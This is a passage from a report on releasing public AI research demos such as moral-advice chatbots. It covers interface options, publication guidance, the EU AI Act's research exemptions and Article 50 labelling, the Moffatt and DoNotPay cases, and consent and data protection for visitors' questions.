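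Replacing a single verdict with a spread of human opinions is the option with the least evidence. Krügel and colleagues (2023) suggested that chatbots should ideally give arguments on both sides, which is similar, but they did not test it. It might work, because people in their study moved in whichever direction the advice pointed, and a balanced answer favors neither side. A spread of opinions, however, often does favor one. A visitor who reads that 55% of annotators disapprove can easily side with the other 45%, but "95% disapprove" is nearly a verdict and adds the pressure of a large majority. A spread might therefore weaken a demo's influence on divisive questions and strengthen it on the rest.

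A demo could also show users that it is inconsistent by running each question several times in slightly different words and displaying all the answers. Each participant in the trolley experiment saw only one of ChatGPT's contradictory answers. Seeing both would have given them a good reason to ignore its advice. The result for Theta's contradictory explanations is consistent with this, although those contradictions were within a single answer and the questions were factual.

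Of these options, linking to sources is the best supported by evidence, but again only for factual questions. A working link on MyCity would have let a doubtful shopkeeper read the city's rule on tips. For a moral verdict, the nearest equivalent would be to show the most similar cases that annotators had judged, along with their judgments. Visitors could then see how little their own situation resembled those cases, or they might be impressed simply because the verdict came with evidence.

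## Written guidance and law on releasing research systems

Research teams don't have to use the notices and wording that did best in these experiments. Their written obligations when putting a prototype online come from publication guidance, conference rules, the law and research ethics. Most of the guidance covers the paper and the model weights, and little of it covers the prototype's web page.

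### Guidance for papers and weights

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and civil society groups, made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It says researchers should describe the possible consequences of their work in every paper and discuss them with colleagues. Research leaders should review risks while a project can still change, and praise people who point out problems. Conferences should assess how seriously authors have considered the consequences, and have a separate panel review risky papers. The panel could suggest a staged release or limit the code to vetted people.

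The recommendations came out five months before AI2 opened Ask Delphi, and they cite Tay among the failures that more forethought might have prevented. But they focus on publication and leave the deployment of products to later work. Partnership on AI concedes that the two are often hard to separate, and a public demo could count as either.

Partnership on AI's rule of thumb that researchers should reflect more on the consequences of papers that contribute more is poorly suited to demos. OpenAI's staff did not consider ChatGPT much of an advance, so under this rule they needed to reflect little on its consequences. Yet it affected the public largely because it was free and people could use it through a text box. Partnership on AI also lists other factors, including how close the research is to high-stakes uses, which fit ChatGPT's legal and medical answers much better.

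Nobody enforces the recommendations. Some companies run their own reviews, but Partnership on AI found that they rarely publish the details. AI2 also did not explain what its reviewers would check after Delphi.

Conferences have more power, because researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. On the 2025 version, authors had to say whether they discussed possible harms, whether an ethics board had approved any research on people, and what safeguards they had put on models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS rejected papers submitted without the checklist, but authors could answer "no" to a question if they gave a reason. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has a similar checklist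 and also requires a limitations section. Its reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review.

These rules cover a demo only if it is part of a submitted paper, and the main penalty is rejection. Review can also happen after the demo is already public. Delphi went online years before the journal version of its paper appeared, so the journal's reviewers had no say in the launch.

Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses, unsuitable uses and test results. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They help people who download weights, but visitors to a demo may never see them. Usually nobody checks whether a card is accurate or whether people follow it, unless a licence makes its limits conditions of use. But in the EU, a statement of intended use can have legal consequences.

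### The research exemptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU law that applies to companies, public bodies and universities, including some outside the EU. It has two exemptions that matter for research prototypes.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation.

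The exemptions depend on two legal terms. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system to a deployer (a person or body that uses it professionally) for first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose.

In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue that these exemptions fit AI research poorly. They point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. On their reading, a team that uses a system in its own laboratory is exempt, but might lose the exemption by publishing the system for others to use.

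The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of researchers who release a talking AI system to find out whether people can tell it from a human. The researchers do not have to tell people that it is an AI, even if they have placed it on the market, because the release is for research. If they also put the same system into service for another purpose, the exemption no longer covers them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

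### Would a university's moral-advice demo be exempt?

Suppose a university in the EU opens a free web page where anyone can describe a dilemma and get a moral judgment. The page carries the university's name, a label describing the system as a research prototype, and a request that visitors not use its answers as advice. The researchers store visitors' questions for study.

The demo is almost certainly an AI system under the Act. Wernick and Meding explain that a model becomes part of a system when developers combine it with something like a user interface, and they give website demos as an example.

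EU product rules can treat a non-profit's activity as commercial, depending on its intentions and how regularly it supplies something. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists does not count as commercial. Wernick and Meding therefore disagree with the argument that the university has not placed the demo on the market because research is not a commercial activity. A public page kept open for a year looks more like regular supply than a single code upload does, but no court has decided the point.

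Winning that argument might not be enough, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" does not mention commercial activity. The Commission treats an organisation as a provider, the Act's term for a responsible developer, if it builds a chatbot and puts it into service for its own use under its own name, and the university fits that description fairly well.

The exemption in Article 2(8) would probably not cover a public page where strangers enter their own dilemmas. They are using the system in real-world conditions, and the university may already have put it into service by opening the page. A laboratory test in which paid volunteers enter invented dilemmas would be much more likely to qualify.

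The demo's best chance is therefore Article 2(6), but that provision requires research to be the "sole" purpose. Collecting data clearly counts as research. Publicity, which Behrooz and colleagues listed among labs' motives, and providing a useful service to visitors are harder to classify that way, and the Act does not specify how much of another purpose is too much.

The university's own description of the system matters because a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies. A notice against using the answers as advice would support the exemption, while a button marked "Get advice" would undermine it. The guidelines do not settle whether the exemption still applies if the researchers want only data but most visitors come for advice. The table gives the most likely results for different versions of the release.

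| What the university releases | Exempt under Article 2(6)? | Must it tell users that they are dealing with an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for recruited participants in one study | Very probably | Probably not |
| Open page that only runs a defined experiment on visitors | Probably, by analogy with the Commission's example | Probably not |
| Open page that answers anyone and stores questions for research | Uncertain | Safest to assume so |
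| The same page, left open after the research ends | Probably not | Yes |
| Weights without an interface | Disputed | No, because this duty applies to systems |

According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, people affected by the Act have asked for clarification of how the research exemptions work in practice, so more guidance may come.

The demo would still be legal without the exemption. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing or access to public benefits. General moral advice is not listed as high-risk, although a demo that judged which students deserved admission could qualify. The most important duty for an ordinary moral-advice page is to tell visitors that they are dealing with an AI.

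Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish only models where possible, to state that the models are for research, and to make users agree to use them only for that purpose. This could reduce a university's legal risk but make the public less safe, because the university would lose control over how people use the model, as Meta did with LLaMA.

### The label that Article 50 requires

Article 50(1) of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the new transparency rules that day. According to the law firm Cobalt, an amendment in July postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems but not the Article 50(1) date.

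Providers must design an interactive system so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission counts a single question and reply as an interaction, so the rule would probably cover a page that gives only short verdicts, as Delphi did. Providers must give notice by the start of the first interaction, and one prominent notice is usually enough.

Several of the notices that makers have favoured would not be enough on their own. These include vague words such as "assistant", technical statements that the system uses a language model, and terms and conditions, which people often don't read. A page like Delphi's would therefore need a plain notice outside its checkbox terms. The system must also disclose that it is an AI when asked.

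An exception applies if it is already obvious that the system is an AI, but the Commission interprets this narrowly. The Commission considers everyone who might foreseeably use the system, including children and people who know little about AI. A tool available only to programmers can qualify, but a page open to the general public probably can't, even with "AI" in its name.

The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as health, legal or financial advice, or long conversations with people in distress. Its examples don't include moral advice, but moral questions can also be medical or legal, and some people will ask them in distress, so a university could not safely assume that one notice would be enough.

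Article 50(2) adds that systems that generate text must generally mark it in a form that other software can detect. Providers whose systems were already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Publishing under an open-source licence does not remove either duty.

Anyone can complain to the authorities. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for businesses, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Authorities must keep fines proportionate and consider whether the breach was deliberate, so a university that words a notice badly is very unlikely to face the maximum.

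A developer outside the EU can also be covered if people in the EU use its system's output. The Commission makes an exception for use that is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. An American university that lets anyone in the world use its demo would find it hard to argue that European use was unforeseeable. It would have a better argument if it limited the demo to US users, as Meta did with BlenderBot 3.

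The Commission says the label should help people avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust. That is optimistic, given how little effect AI labels had in the experiments. Article 50 protects people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human, but it does not require the university to tell visitors how often the system's answers are wrong or whose moral opinions they reflect.

### What Moffatt and DoNotPay mean for a free demo

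After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's web page said it did not give the discount after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline had suggested that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Blanchard and colleagues cite the case as a sign that disclosing the risk of error gives an organisation only limited protection.

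A university would be equally unwise to blame its model. The case also suggests that a correct answer elsewhere on a site may not excuse a wrong one from the chatbot, which matters for a service like MyCity. But the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

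Several of these points would be harder to prove in a claim over a free moral-advice demo. The visitor has bought nothing, so a duty of care is less certain. A clear notice not to use the answers as advice makes it less reasonable to rely on them. A moral verdict may also be neither true nor false, and it rarely causes a loss measurable in money.

The defence would be weaker if the same page promised expert guidance or if the university could foresee that the system's answers would injure someone. The tribunal did not have to decide how much a research disclaimer protects its author, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that everyone who releases a free demo is liable for its mistakes, or that every disclaimer is effective.

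DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. An order that the FTC finalised in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

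The FTC did not have to show that a particular customer had lost a case. The lesson for companies is to test claims about what a prototype can do before making them, and not to expect small print to correct a misleading headline. This also applies to free services, since a company can use them to attract business. Meta's chief AI scientist promised that Galactica could write whole papers, which is the kind of claim that needs evidence.

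The order does not make false answers illegal in themselves. It binds DoNotPay and came from a settlement, so no court ruled on research demos. The FTC generally has no authority over genuine non-profits, including many universities, although other consumer laws may apply. A lab that describes its prototype modestly, reports its test results and sells nothing is in a very different position from DoNotPay.

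### When visitors' questions become research data

People ask moral-advice demos about abortions, affairs, debts and whether they should go on living, so their questions can reveal a great deal about them. Researchers may need some of this text to run the demo, but studying it for a paper is a different use.

In the US, ethics boards review federally funded research on people, and many universities apply the same rules to their other research. The rules cover systematic studies meant to produce general knowledge, if the researchers get information about living people by interacting with them or by using identifiable private records. Analysing thousands of visitors' dilemmas for publication could count, especially if the researchers can connect them to accounts or internet addresses, but reading a log to find out why a server crashed normally would not. Low-risk studies often qualify for a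 lighter review, though the university's review office usually decides this rather than the team that built the demo.

Talat and colleagues raise a related concern about the people who supplied Delphi's training judgments, quoting New York University's guidance that asking for someone's opinion "could be human subjects research". That concern seems to apply at least as much to unpaid visitors who describe their own lives as to paid workers who judge invented situations.

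AI2 used visitors' queries to improve Delphi, which shows how easily questions to a demo become research material. A team that expects to do this should decide on consent and review before it releases the demo. It should do the same before a randomised comparison of disclaimer wording, which would have shown whether Delphi's disclaimers worked, because that is an experiment on the visitors.

Ethics boards concentrate on the people who take part in a study. Partnership on AI warns that this makes them less useful for judging wider consequences. A board might approve how a university stores questions without asking what happens when somebody follows a bad verdict from the system, so the university needs to examine both.

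Good consent would ask visitors separately whether they agree to use the demo, to let researchers study their question, and to have its text published, instead of combining these choices in a single "I agree" button. Visitors might accept some of these uses but not others. The page should explain how long the researchers will keep the question and how to have it deleted. It should also let people refuse to share their data and still get an answer, unless the study cannot work without the data.

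The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is stricter than many demos' terms. When a university relies on consent, visitors must actively give it, so a box ticked by default, like the one on BlenderBot 3's page, would not be enough. Information about health, religion or sex life needs either explicit consent or another specific legal ground, which can include research with proper safeguards. These rules still apply to systems exempt from the AI Act, because the Commission says Article 2(6) leaves data protection law and research ethics standards in place.

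The exemption also makes ethics review harder to avoid. A university that tells a regulator its demo exists solely for scientific research cannot easily tell its own ethics board that the visitors are ordinary users rather than research subjects.

Even a careful consent process covers only the user. Someone who asks whether to forgive a sister's affair also tells the researchers about the sister, who hasn't consented. Removing names helps, but a detailed story can still identify her to people who know the family. Researchers can reduce that risk by publishing statistics or rewritten examples instead of the original questions, and by sharing the full text only with researchers who agree to protect it.
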